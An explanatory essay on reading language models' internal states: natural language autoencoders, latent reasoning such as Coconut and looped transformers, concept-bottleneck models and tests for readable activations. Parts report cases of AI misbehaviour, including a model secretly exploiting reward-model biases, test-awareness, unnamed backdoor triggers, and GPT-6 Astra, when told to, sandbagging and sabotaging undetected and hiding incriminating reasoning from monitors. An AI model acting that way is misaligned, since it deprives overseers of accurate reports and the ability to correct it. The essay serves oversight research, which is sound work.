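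The scoring may also have favoured the autoencoder somewhat. The researchers thought an earlier grader had given too little credit for evidence from inside a model, so they added a rule to credit such evidence. They checked the rules against 22 reports they had graded by hand, then finalised them before grading all the runs.

A more basic problem is that the verbalizer started as a copy of the target model, so it had also learned about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the training as drawing out this hidden knowledge. Because the information could have come from the verbalizer's own weights rather than the target's activations, a successful audit doesn't show that the target's state encoded the idea of exploiting a bias when it added the chocolate, or that this idea caused it to do so. An auditor may not care about the source, since either one would reveal the secret.

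### A belief, or something that varies with the situation?

Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in Opus 4.6 tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but they object that nobody has shown this state to be a belief that Opus is being tested. A state that represented how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is laid out like a benchmark question, would respond to all three changes in the same way.

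The objection is strong against the comparison with real use and the more realistic prompts, because both change the wording of the prompt as well as the situation. On SWE-bench Verified, some explanations named the benchmark, but Opus may have recognised the format from its training text without concluding anything about its own situation.

This objection is somewhat weaker against the steering result, because the vector came from a prompt stating that a test was under way, not from a benchmark's layout. But the vector might represent testing as a topic rather than a belief about the model's own situation. There is some evidence that the measure fails to separate the two, since both of the real coding sessions that the grader marked as aware were conversations about designing evaluations.

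A belief should also affect what a model does, so if Opus thinks it is in a test, it should act differently wherever that matters. Apart from the drop in written suspicions after steering, the three changes show only that the explanations vary with the situation, not that Opus was more careful or honest when the explanations mentioned a test.

In the odd-number experiment, Opus's behaviour does change, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a belief about the reward comes before the choice of number. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker interpretation. The steering vector carries the content of the edit, so Opus may respond as it would if told in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. The state would then affect the choice, but it might be a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers rather than a belief.

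The language cases have the same ambiguity. The explanations described the user as really being a Russian speaker, but the state might equally have been an early decision to answer in Russian. Faulty data that paired English prompts with Russian answers could have taught the model either one. The researchers still found the fault, because both interpretations pointed to the same data. The distinction matters more in a safety test, because Opus's good behaviour may carry over to ordinary use if the model only recognises the format, but may not if it believes that someone is checking.

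Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating explanations as hypotheses and checking them with other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that these checks work best where they are least needed. Researchers can check a claim about arithmetic with an attribution graph, but they know the right answer about a hidden goal only when researchers have trained the model to have one.

They propose a check that takes little compute and uses the same method as the rhyme experiment. An auditor edits the part of an explanation that describes what the state does, then runs the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. If the rebuilt activation doesn't change, the reconstruction score doesn't support that part. If it does change, the auditor can steer the model with the difference between the two activations and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation implies.

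The first half of this check would help identify unsupported claims. The second half is less decisive. Steering towards "mouse" failed about half the time even when the explanation seemed right, so a failure is only weak evidence against the explanation. A success may show only that the edited words can influence the model. Making the same edit where the original claim is known to be false would give some idea of how often an edit succeeds for that reason alone.

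### What a model can't put into words

All of these methods can miss information that a model holds but can't express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model may be unable to name its own trigger even when other techniques can detect it in the activations, and a verbalizer that starts as a copy of that model might also be unable to name it. They call this concern speculative and say it doesn't seem to have hindered their audits so far, but auditors can't easily tell what they have missed.

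A model may also fail to mention something it could express. Lederman and Mahowald applied the logit lens to trials in which the models denied that anyone had injected a concept. In the middle layers, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, but the last layers suppressed this increase. On ordinary questions whose answer was no, injection made "yes" less likely, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the difference.

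*Latent Introspection* (2026) describes the same pattern in an open model and shows that a different prompt can bring out some of the missing information. When the prompt accurately explained how a model might detect such an injection, sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. The answers also carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, up from 0.62. Identifying the concept every time would take about 3.2 bits. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that such answers show the model recognizing the concept, because steering makes the concept's name more likely anyway.

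Either way, a model's denial is weak evidence that its activations lack the information. Omissions from a verbalizer's explanation are also hard to interpret. In Denamganaï's experiments, a linear probe could detect that a hint had influenced an answer, but the explanations never mentioned the hint. The verbalizer may have been unable to describe the hint's influence, or it may have left it out because mentioning it did little to improve the reconstruction. Training the verbalizer to answer direct questions about hints would help tell which explanation is right.

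Some kinds of information may not suit a short description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their explanations give no insight into the geometry of a model's representations or the algorithms it uses. However, a verbalizer may be able to read information that a model stores non-linearly, which linear probes and sparse autoencoders could miss.

### Use in production

Despite these gaps, Anthropic now relies on such tools in its everyday safety work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that the company's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work and towards research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

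Reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic has also investigated serious incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and computers, in which it mattered what the model was responding to when it acted.

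Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activations into text has been easier. Anthropic now bases some of the monitors it runs on its production models on tools that do this. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

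## Can a model be trained to hold its internal states in human language?

All the readers described so far work on models that nobody trained to have readable activations. A natural language autoencoder, for example, leaves the target model unchanged, so it has to describe whatever that model's activations contain. Developers could instead change the model itself by making it write down its intermediate results, making it build its predictions from named concepts, or rewarding hidden states that a decoder can turn into text.

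### Writing the state down

Every model that reasons in text already holds some of its state in human language. Each pass through the network produces a token, which is added to the text before the next pass. Later tokens can also attend to earlier activations, but attention at each layer can use only the output of the layer below. If a result first appears at layer 60, later tokens can use it from layer 61 onward, but the model has to write it out as text before the early layers can work on it.

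When a calculation has too many steps for one forward pass, the model has to do part of it in text. That text is then part of the model's working memory, and a person can read it.

It isn't obvious that the words keep their ordinary meaning when a model uses them this way. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the usual explanation in *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, drawing on work at Google DeepMind. A model first learns to predict text that people wrote, so it starts out using each word roughly as people do. Later training can weaken this link, because it rewards the reasoning only for leading to good answers. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the update is

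$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(a)\,\nabla \log p(c, a \mid q)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $c$ is the written reasoning, $a$ is the answer and $R$ is the reward. The reward depends only on $a$, so training makes reasoning more probable when a good answer follows it, whether or not a person could understand the reasoning.

OpenAI deliberately leaves the written reasoning out of the reward. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains that training that judges only the outcome creates no direct incentive to keep a misaligned plan out of the written reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the reasoning from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable.

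This gives researchers a fairly faithful but incomplete record. A model can still do a lot of computation within a single forward pass, and the reward doesn't prevent the text from becoming terse or garbled.

### Reasoning without words

Writing a token also discards most of what the model has computed. The activation that produces a token can hold thousands of times as many bits as the token itself. Latent reasoning avoids this loss by passing vectors instead of tokens from one step to the next.

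The best-known method is Coconut, which Meta introduced in 2024. A model that reasons in text picks a token $y_t$ and looks up its embedding $e(y_t)$ as the next input. Coconut skips the token and feeds the last layer's hidden state $h_t$ straight back into the first layer:

$$x_{t+1} = e(y_t) \quad \text{(text)} \qquad\qquad x_{t+1} = h_t \quad \text{(Coconut)}$$

This also changes how the model learns. Gradients can pass through $h_t$ but not through the choice of a token, so training can adjust each intermediate vector in whatever way improves the final answer, with no pressure to make it represent words.

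Other methods stay closer to the vocabulary. Instead of choosing one token, they feed back an average of all the word embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities:

$$x_{t+1} = \sum_i p_i\, e_i$$

If the weights are 0.7 for "north" and 0.3 for "south", a person can read the two words, but the mixture could mean either that the answer is probably north or that the model is keeping both routes open. The restriction is also loose, because a vocabulary like Gemma-3-27B's contains far more embeddings than each embedding has numbers, so mixtures of them can in principle vary in every direction that an ordinary activation can. With enough training, small differences in the weights could carry information unrelated to the words. Redwood Research counts these mixtures as opaque because the model never received averaged words when it was learning from human text.

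A recurrent-depth model, or looped transformer, still writes ordinary tokens, but it runs some of its layers several times before writing each one, so it can do more computation per token.

| Design | What returns to the first layer | Longest computation without text |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | One token | One pass |
| Looped transformer, whole network run $k$ times | The current vector, then a token after $k$ runs | $k$ passes |
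| Mixture of embeddings | A weighted average of words | All the reasoning steps |
| Coconut | The last hidden state | All the reasoning steps |

Redwood Research propose measuring the last column as a number of basic operations. They count the longest chain of operations that doesn't pass through text, and for a standard transformer this is roughly

$$D \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 17\big)$$

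where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the length of each activation and $n$ is the number of tokens. The logarithms appear because a computer can add up many numbers in pairs, which takes few rounds. A model with 60 layers, activations of 8,192 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of $60 \times (52 + 17 + 17) = 5{,}160$, however long its written reasoning is. Running all its layers twice per token doubles this to 10,320, the same as an ordinary 120-layer model. A thousand steps of Coconut would raise it to more than 5 million. Redwood Research put every open model that reasons in text at 17,000 or less.

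The measure depends on what counts as text, and a passage doesn't count just because its words are English. Suppose a developer puts a natural language autoencoder inside the loop. After each step, it turns the last layer's activation into a long passage, then turns the passage back into a vector for the next step. If the reconstruction is nearly perfect, the model works just like Coconut, and the developer could remove the passages without changing its answers. Redwood Research therefore count this design as opaque too. They think training could easily turn the passages into an arbitrary code for the vectors, even though every word would be English.

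How much capability a model loses by reasoning in text is unclear. *What is neuralese?*, a September 2026 post, argues that reasoning carried forward as vectors (nicknamed "neuralese") could in theory make models much more efficient, but that nobody has yet demonstrated the benefit. Small latent reasoning models do use fewer steps, but that doesn't show what a frontier model would gain.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

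The question became practical on 1 September 2026, when the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, which came out two days later. The report relied on an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). The recurrent loops cover only part of the network, according to Kahn (2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*).

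OpenAI's staff didn't deny this. Pachocki replied on X that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. According to Kahn, Pachocki and several colleagues also said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, which nearly confirms the report. Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later.

If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra's looping falls far short of a thousand steps of Coconut, and the model still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. But outsiders can't check the figure, and even a factor of two could be significant. Redwood Research estimates that doubling the depth through looping would equal years of ordinary scaling. *What is neuralese?* adds that the amount of looping may be a setting that OpenAI could turn up. Several of the experts Kahn cites worried less about Astra than about other companies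 adopting the technique and taking it further.

OpenAI confirms in its formal documents that Astra is harder to monitor, but doesn't link this to the model's architecture. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. The training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models learn to produce chains of thought and doesn't mention recurrent depth.

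Pachocki gives three other reasons for the decline. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning. Finally, better initial training has made them much more capable without any written reasoning.

Independent writers disagree about whether looping contributed. Redwood Research says the cause is unclear but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka doubts that looping contributed in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026). According to a translation published by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), he thinks Astra's reasoning is shorter because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. He points out that GPT-5.6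 Luna needs 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable for that reason.

This is a good explanation for shorter reasoning, but not for what OpenAI measured. Making fewer mistakes wouldn't obviously make a model better at controlling what it writes or more likely to leave out incriminating details. Pachocki's reasons could explain both without any looping. To find out how much looping matters, researchers would need to compare two models that differ only in looping.

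### Building predictions from named concepts

Written reasoning makes the text readable but leaves the activations as they were. Guide Labs, a company that designs interpretable models, changes the activation just before the model uses it to predict a token. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describe the basic design. An ordinary transformer computes the final hidden state $h$, but the model doesn't pass $h$ to the output matrix. It first estimates how strongly each of many concepts is present, from 0 to 1, and then builds a new state from the concepts' vectors:

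$$\bar h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} k_i K_i + \sum_{j=1}^{m} u_j U_j$$

The first sum covers concepts that people have named, such as "legal" or "apology", with strengths $k_i$ and vectors $K_i$. The second covers the typically far larger set of concepts that the model learns on its own. The model predicts the next token from $\bar h$ alone.

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers label the directions after training. Here the labels come first, and the whole model trains with the concepts in place. The training loss has four parts:

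$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$$

The token loss is the usual penalty for bad predictions. The concept loss ties each named concept to its label. The labels apply to a whole chunk of text, so they show that "legal" occurs somewhere in the chunk but not at which token. The model therefore combines its estimates $p_t$ for the individual tokens into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

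$$P = 1 - \prod_t (1 - p_t)$$

For three tokens with estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this gives $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.64$. Training pushes $P$ towards 1 when the chunk has the label, but $P$ can get close to 1 without the model finding the right token. For example, in a chunk of 100 tokens, an estimate of 0.03 for every token gives $P = 0.95$.

The independence loss penalises any correlation between the named part and the discovered part, so that the model doesn't store the same information in both. The reconstruction loss trains the discovered part to equal whatever remains of $h$ after subtracting the vectors of the correct named concepts:

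$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \Big\lVert \hat u - \Big(h - \sum_i k_i^{\text{true}} K_i\Big) \Big\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat u$ is the second sum in the formula for $\bar h$, and $k_i^{\text{true}}$ is the label for concept $i$.

Everything after $\bar h$ is simple arithmetic, so we can calculate each concept's effect on a token's score exactly. If $w_y$ is the output matrix's row for the token $y$, concept $i$ adds $k_i\,(K_i \cdot w_y)$ to that token's score. Suppose "legal" has a strength of 0.8 and the dot product of its vector with the row for "court" is 2.5. The concept then adds 2 to the score for "court", and setting its strength to zero removes that 2. The concept's strength is part of the calculation that produces the word, whereas a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use.

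This guarantee covers only the last step. Ismail and colleagues leave the transformer itself unchanged, and later tokens attend to its ordinary activations, not to $\bar h$. If such a model inferred that Dallas is in Texas before predicting "Austin", it would do so in layers that aren't tied to concepts. The concept list could show that "state capitals" raised the score for "Austin", but not how the model identified Texas.

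In June 2026 the company published results for Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model built this way, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. An automated system labelled a training corpus of more than a trillion tokens with over 33,000 concepts, such as gradient descent, state elections and Mediterranean cuisine. The new design also adds a leftover vector $\varepsilon$ to $\bar h$ for whatever neither kind of concept captures. Its effect on each score is as easy to calculate as a concept's, but the vector has no name.

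To measure how much the concept module reduces capability, Guide Labs trained models with and without it over a thousandfold range of computing power. The models with the module had a slightly higher loss, and the gap stayed constant as they grew. This is the most useful evidence on the module's effect, because the paired models differ only in the module. For Steerling-8B, the company extrapolated from much smaller models and predicted the final loss to within 0.11 nats. An error of that size changes perplexity, a standard measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by about 12%. The forecast is respectable, but it can't show that the penalty stays small at 8 billion parameters.

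Guide Labs also compare Steerling-8B with other open models on seven benchmarks. One of these, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems and has a large effect on the averages:

| Model | Training compute | Average of seven | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 60.4 |
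| Llama 3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 61.9 |

The company describes Steerling-8B as ahead of models with comparable training budgets. Its lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek 7B depends entirely on GSM8K, where it scored 44.4 and they scored 13.1 and 17.4. LLaDA, which had a training budget similar to those two models, was well ahead of all three. Differences in training data could easily explain results like these, so the table shows that a concept-based model can be competent, but not how much performance it loses by using concepts.

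Guide Labs report that larger models also became more interpretable on four measures, including how accurately they detect labelled concepts and what share of each prediction passes through concepts. In their earlier experiments, detection accuracy had stayed flat as models grew. Some of these measures are close to what the models are trained to optimize, so improvement with scale isn't surprising. But it is some evidence against the worry that larger models would learn to bypass the concepts when making predictions.

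Even a perfect list of concepts can fail to distinguish sentences with opposite meanings. "The court overturned the election result" and "The court did not overturn the election result" could both activate "state elections" and "legal" equally strongly. The difference would then have to be in the discovered concepts, the leftover vector or the layers before them. A richer set of labels could include negation, but $\bar h$ is a sum, so marking what is negated, or who did what to whom, would take a separate concept for each combination. For 33,000 concepts, there are more than a billion ordered pairs.

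### Rewarding states that a decoder can read

A decoder that writes sentences doesn't have this limitation. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, train a latent reasoning model to translate its own hidden steps into text. Their method, SELR, starts from problems with written solutions. The model reads a question and produces a few latent thoughts as Coconut does, feeding each last hidden state back in as the next input. It then uses the thoughts in two ways. In one run, it gets the question and the thoughts and has to give the answer. In the other, it gets only the thoughts and an instruction to describe the reasoning in them, and has to reproduce the written solution. The loss adds the two errors together:

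$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|a|}\log p(a \mid q, Z) \;-\; \frac{1}{|c|}\log p(c \mid Z)$$

Here $Z$ is the sequence of latent thoughts, $q$ is the question, $a$ is the answer and $c$ is the written solution. Each error is a per-token average. The second term changes the latent thoughts because its gradients flow back into the forward passes that produced them. An activation oracle also learns to write text about hidden states, but its training doesn't change those states.

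The model doesn't see the question while it decodes, so it can't solve the problem again from the start. The thoughts have to contain whatever information the model needs to write the solution.

Training on both errors from the start gave limited results, especially for text-only models. Zhao and colleagues therefore begin with one thought per written step and train the model to decode a single thought into its matching step. For text-only models, they then fix the number of thoughts and switch to decoding the whole solution. For models that also process images, they keep decoding one step at a time, because the steps are long and decoding the whole solution made the text worse. Those models have three thoughts, one each for a summary of the problem, a description of the image and the reasoning. They also tried to teach the model to decide when to stop thinking, but found this too hard to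 train.

In the reported experiments, SELR was more accurate than the methods it was compared with and used fewer tokens, so making the thoughts readable didn't seem to reduce capability. One likely reason is that the written solutions provide training information that latent reasoning otherwise lacks, because nobody can write down the correct vector for a hidden step.

*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) replaces the vectors with a new set of discrete tokens, learned from written reasoning rendered as images. These tokens have no ordinary meaning, so a separate decoder turns them into sentences. In the paper's examples, the math in the decoded steps was correct, but other details were sometimes wrong, such as "Ethan" for "Eliza" or "miles" for "meters". The paper treats these errors as harmless because the answers were still right. But they show that the decoder fills in plausible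 details it doesn't have, much as the verbalizers in earlier sections do, so an auditor who needed to know which person the model's reasoning was about would get a wrong name stated as fact.

### Do the decoded steps affect the answer?

SELR's loss rewards a correct answer and a correct explanation, but it doesn't require the answer to depend on what the explanation describes. Suppose the first half of each latent thought stores "6 × 7 = 42" in a form the decoder can read, and the second half stores 42 in a form the model uses to answer. The answer and explanation errors could both be zero, yet changing the first half would change only the explanation. A real model might well use the same information for both, because this takes less capacity, but we can't tell from the loss whether it does.

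A second problem is that the training text comes from a dataset of worked solutions, so the decoder learns to produce the solution a person would write, even if the model reached its answer by a shortcut. Rewarding readable text can produce text that pleases its reader without changing the computation. Rewarding reconstruction also didn't make the text true in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, where the autoencoder started from false summaries.

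The strongest warning comes from *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026), which examined two leading latent reasoning models. On logic problems, the models could almost always give the same answers without latent reasoning, so they rarely needed whatever a decoder found in those hidden steps.

On problems where the latent steps did matter, the known correct solution could be decoded from them up to 65–93% of the time when the models answered correctly. The paper also gives a method for finding a solution without knowing it in advance and then verifying it. This worked for most of the correct answers and only a minority of the incorrect ones, so the decoded text has some connection with whether the reasoning succeeded. This doesn't establish that the decoded steps led to the answers, because easy problems may make it simpler both to answer correctly and to decode a solution.

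*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that a simple linear map can rebuild the written steps from the latent vectors with high fidelity, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. A linear map has little ability to solve the problem itself, so this is better evidence of what the vectors contain than a fluent decoder's output. This result alone doesn't show whether the model uses the information the map recovers. The tense probes, for example, worked on networks that had no need for tense.

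Training a model to explain its computation, and not just to produce good solutions, would require explanations based on experiments on the model. In the Dallas example, researchers could label "the model used Texas" as true because replacing Texas with California changed the answer to Sacramento. They could then reward the model for predicting the results of such changes, including cases where it used a shortcut. Each label would require an intervention, which takes much more work than copying a solution from a dataset, and flawed interventions could teach the model wrong explanations.

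### Can computation with vectors be linguistic at all?

One objection applies to all of these methods. In *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* (2026), Mickens argues that neither the text a model writes nor the linguistic features researchers extract from its internal states are a reliable guide to what it computes. A stronger version is that a neural network only multiplies and adds vectors, so its computation is never linguistic, even though its input and output are words. On this view, our descriptions only make the computation look familiar.

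The weaker claim fits much of the evidence so far, including probes that detect unused information and fluent explanations full of false details, but the stronger claim doesn't follow from it. A laptop stores this sentence as a pattern of electric charges, none of which is a word. We still say that the laptop stores a sentence, because the pattern preserves the words and their order, and programs can search or edit them. Vectors could store a sentence in the same way. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes how even early word embeddings turned relations between words into regular relations between vectors, and how researchers later recovered grammar and the roles of words in a sentence from the activations of models such as BERT. The answer therefore depends on how the vectors combine and what the model does with them, not on whether the model computes with vectors.

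This reply shows only that a hidden state could be organised like language. The methods also help to produce the categories they find. *Xeno-Interpretability* mentions one technique that starts with a concept chosen by a person, builds a direction for it and measures how sensitive the model is to that direction. A clear result shows that the model responds to something related to the concept, but the model's own categories may be quite different.

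A model's internal state can be accurate, useful and easy to describe in human language without being in human language. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts experiments in which researchers trained a small GPT-like model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers changed this representation, the model's behaviour changed too, so the model was using it. A person can describe that state in English, for instance by saying that a certain square is occupied, but the model had learned from lists of moves and had never processed an English sentence.

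## How would one test a model trained that way?

To find out what was achieved by training a model so that a reader can put each of its internal states into words, researchers need to compare it with a control model. The control starts from the same weights and trains on the same text in the same order, but without the extra training for readability. If a reader describes the internal states of both models equally well, the extra training made no difference, even if the descriptions look good.

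### Two copies of one model

Dingeto has run a small version of this experiment on Pythia-160M. One copy continued its ordinary training. The other had a second term in its loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next word}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}}$ is the error of linear classifiers that have to detect, from an activation, which of 64 chosen words appeared in the recent text. Reducing it changes the model as well as the classifiers. Dingeto then trained new probes and new verbalizers on both copies:

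| Measure | Trained for readability | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's AUC for the chosen words | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77–0.80 |
| Words in the verbalizer's text that were true | 44–46% | about 6% |
| Chosen words in the input that the verbalizer named | 29% | 7% |

The training raised the next-word loss by 0.010 nats, too little to distinguish from zero. Words outside the chosen set were no easier to read in the trained model than in its twin.

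The new probes were essential because, in a version with 512 words, the original classifiers reached a low loss by predicting "absent" nearly every time, and a new probe could recover almost nothing. Researchers should therefore train new probes for both models, with the same data and computing power, after all other training ends. Dingeto found that the readability faded within a few hundred steps of further fine-tuning.

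A model can also become easier to describe by storing less. In the small models trained on stories, Dingeto tried the more obvious method of pushing each activation towards its own reconstruction. This erased details that a probe could previously recover, although the model predicted text as well as before. A full test should therefore check that the trained model still holds the same information as its twin.

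### Replacing the state with its text

In a substitution test, the model processes ordinary text up to a chosen layer. A reader describes the activation at every token, a reconstructor rebuilds each activation from its description alone, and the later layers continue from the rebuilt activations. The test replaces the activation at every token because, if any were left intact, attention could draw on them for information missing from the descriptions.

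The result is the next-word loss, which is the average of $-\log p$ for the word that actually comes next. Researchers usually compare it with two other losses:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{average}} - L_{\text{text}}}{L_{\text{average}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose the loss is 2.0 with the original states, 6.0 when the average state replaces each of them, and 2.8 with the states rebuilt from text. The loss recovered is then $(6.0 - 2.8)/(6.0 - 2.0) = 0.80$. A score of 1 means the rebuilt states gave the same loss as the originals, and 0 means they did no better than the average state.

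This provides information that the fraction of variance explained (FVE) doesn't, because a small part of an activation can strongly affect the output. In Hao's experiment, for example, a rebuilt change with an FVE of about 0.5 usually failed to preserve the model's top prediction.

A score of 0.80 can still hide a large loss of capability, as critics of sparse autoencoders have argued about similar scores. A model can hardly predict anything when every state is replaced by the average state, so almost any reconstruction beats that baseline. A worse baseline raises the score further. If setting every state to zero gave a loss of 13 (an invented figure), the same reconstructed states would score 0.93.

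The increase from 2.0 to 2.8 means that the model typically gives the right word less than half its former probability, since $e^{-0.8} \approx 0.45$. The critics prefer to ask how much training compute a model would need to reach the worse loss. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that loss depends on compute $C$ as

$$L(C) = 1.5 + 0.5\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{-0.15}$$

where $C_0$ is the compute that produced the original model. A loss of 2.8 then corresponds to about one six-hundredth of $C_0$. By this kind of estimate, GPT-4 did about as well as a model with a tenth of its training compute when its states passed through OpenAI's 16-million-direction sparse autoencoder, from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). That was the best result the critics knew of.

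Researchers should therefore report the raw losses and the equivalent compute as well as the ratio. They can also give the model exams while it runs on the rebuilt states, as some studies cited in *Decomposing the dark matter of sparse autoencoders* did.

Training the later layers on rebuilt states could improve the score. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, did something similar when they fine-tuned a language model around a finished sparse autoencoder. When the states are rebuilt from text, however, the later layers might learn to use a private code, so the test would need a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer.

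Like the FVE, this score may depend largely on the last few words of the input. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites earlier work in which deleting an explanation's paragraph about the final token ruined the reconstruction, while deleting the other two paragraphs barely affected it. A useful baseline is therefore a reconstructor that receives only those last few words, and the explanation should be scored only on how much it improves on that baseline.

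### A result that appears only inside the model

Even a text that beats this baseline might only describe the input. To test whether it contains anything the model worked out, researchers need problems with an intermediate result that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

Suppose a model learns invented facts from two separate sets of documents. One set gives each person's animal, out of 64, and the other gives each animal's shed, out of eight. For example, Tamsin keeps a heron, and the heron sleeps in shed 5. The model then has to complete "Tamsin's animal sleeps in shed number" with a single digit. No document links Tamsin to a shed, so the model can't have memorised the answer. If it answers "5" and the text for the state just before the answer mentions a heron, the reader has recovered information that is in neither the prompt nor the output.

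Li and colleagues' experiments showed why the reader must not have learned these facts itself. Even if it had learned only which animals sleep in which shed, it could narrow "5" down to eight animals, and its chance of guessing correctly would be 1 in 8 instead of 1 in 64. Each animal should also be the right answer equally often, so that a reader that keeps giving the same answer, like the models that kept answering "apple", does no better than chance.

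Guessing among 64 equally likely animals succeeds 1.6% of the time. Suppose a weak reader is right 5% of the time, which is an invented figure. The table gives the number of right answers that guessing would reach less than 1% of the time, and the probability that the weak reader reaches it:

| Questions | Right by guessing, on average | Right answers needed | Probability that the weak reader gets there |
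|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 6 | 38% |
| 200 | 3.1 | 9 | 67% |
| 400 | 6.3 | 14 | 94% |

A test with 100 questions would miss this reader more often than not, so a failure on a small test means little.

Bazzani and Mossing used a looser version of this test. They told Qwen3-8B to answer competition maths problems with just a number, took the activation at the last token before the answer, and had a judge check whether the verbalizer's text mentioned a plausible method, such as Vieta's formula. A verbalizer that had recovered the problem from the activation could suggest a plausible method without any information about the method Qwen used. It couldn't guess the heron that way, because the link between Tamsin and the heron is arbitrary.

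*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* used a two-step lookup task much like the one with the sheds, along with chess puzzles, a grid game and list sorting. Researchers trained models to do these tasks without writing out any steps, then asked the models to describe their reasoning. This tests how well a model describes its own reasoning, and a reader with access to the activations might describe it better or worse.

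The scoring should accept only the exact animal, because "some kind of bird" would be right too often. Rewarding the text for being true can make it vague. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded a verbalizer for claims that a judge could verify, long training made its text vague and full of hedges, so they used the reward only for the last 50 steps. This made the checkable claims more accurate, but the verbalizer became worse at naming concepts they had injected.

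### Who chased whom

Researchers can test for language-like organisation by checking whether "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" stay distinct for pairings that the readability training never included. Checking only whether a text names the right animal is not enough, because it could do so every time even if the state held only a loose collection of concepts.

Twelve animals make 66 possible pairs. Training might use 50 of them, in both orders, and leave out the other 16. Every animal would still appear in training, both chasing and being chased. If the state has reusable parts for "dog as chaser" and "cat as chased", 24 such parts are enough to encode all 132 ordered combinations. A model that learned a separate code for each combination should fail on the ones left out.

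Several details of the design matter:

- The activation should come from a later sentence that is the same in every case, such as "Then it started to rain", so that the nearest words give nothing away.
- Some sentences should be passive. "The cat was chased by the dog" puts the cat first but describes the same event as "the dog chased the cat", so a reader that only recovers the order of the words will get it wrong.
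- A pair should count as correct only if the reader gets both orders right. A reader that always writes "the dog chased the cat" is right about half the sentences but none of the pairs, while one that flips a coin for each sentence gets a quarter of the pairs.

The reconstructor can take a similar test. If $z_{dc}$ is the text for the dog chasing the cat, and $h_{dc}$ and $h_{cd}$ are the activations for the two events, the rebuilt activation should be closer to the right one:

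$$\lVert \mathrm{AR}(z_{dc}) - h_{dc} \rVert < \lVert \mathrm{AR}(z_{dc}) - h_{cd} \rVert$$

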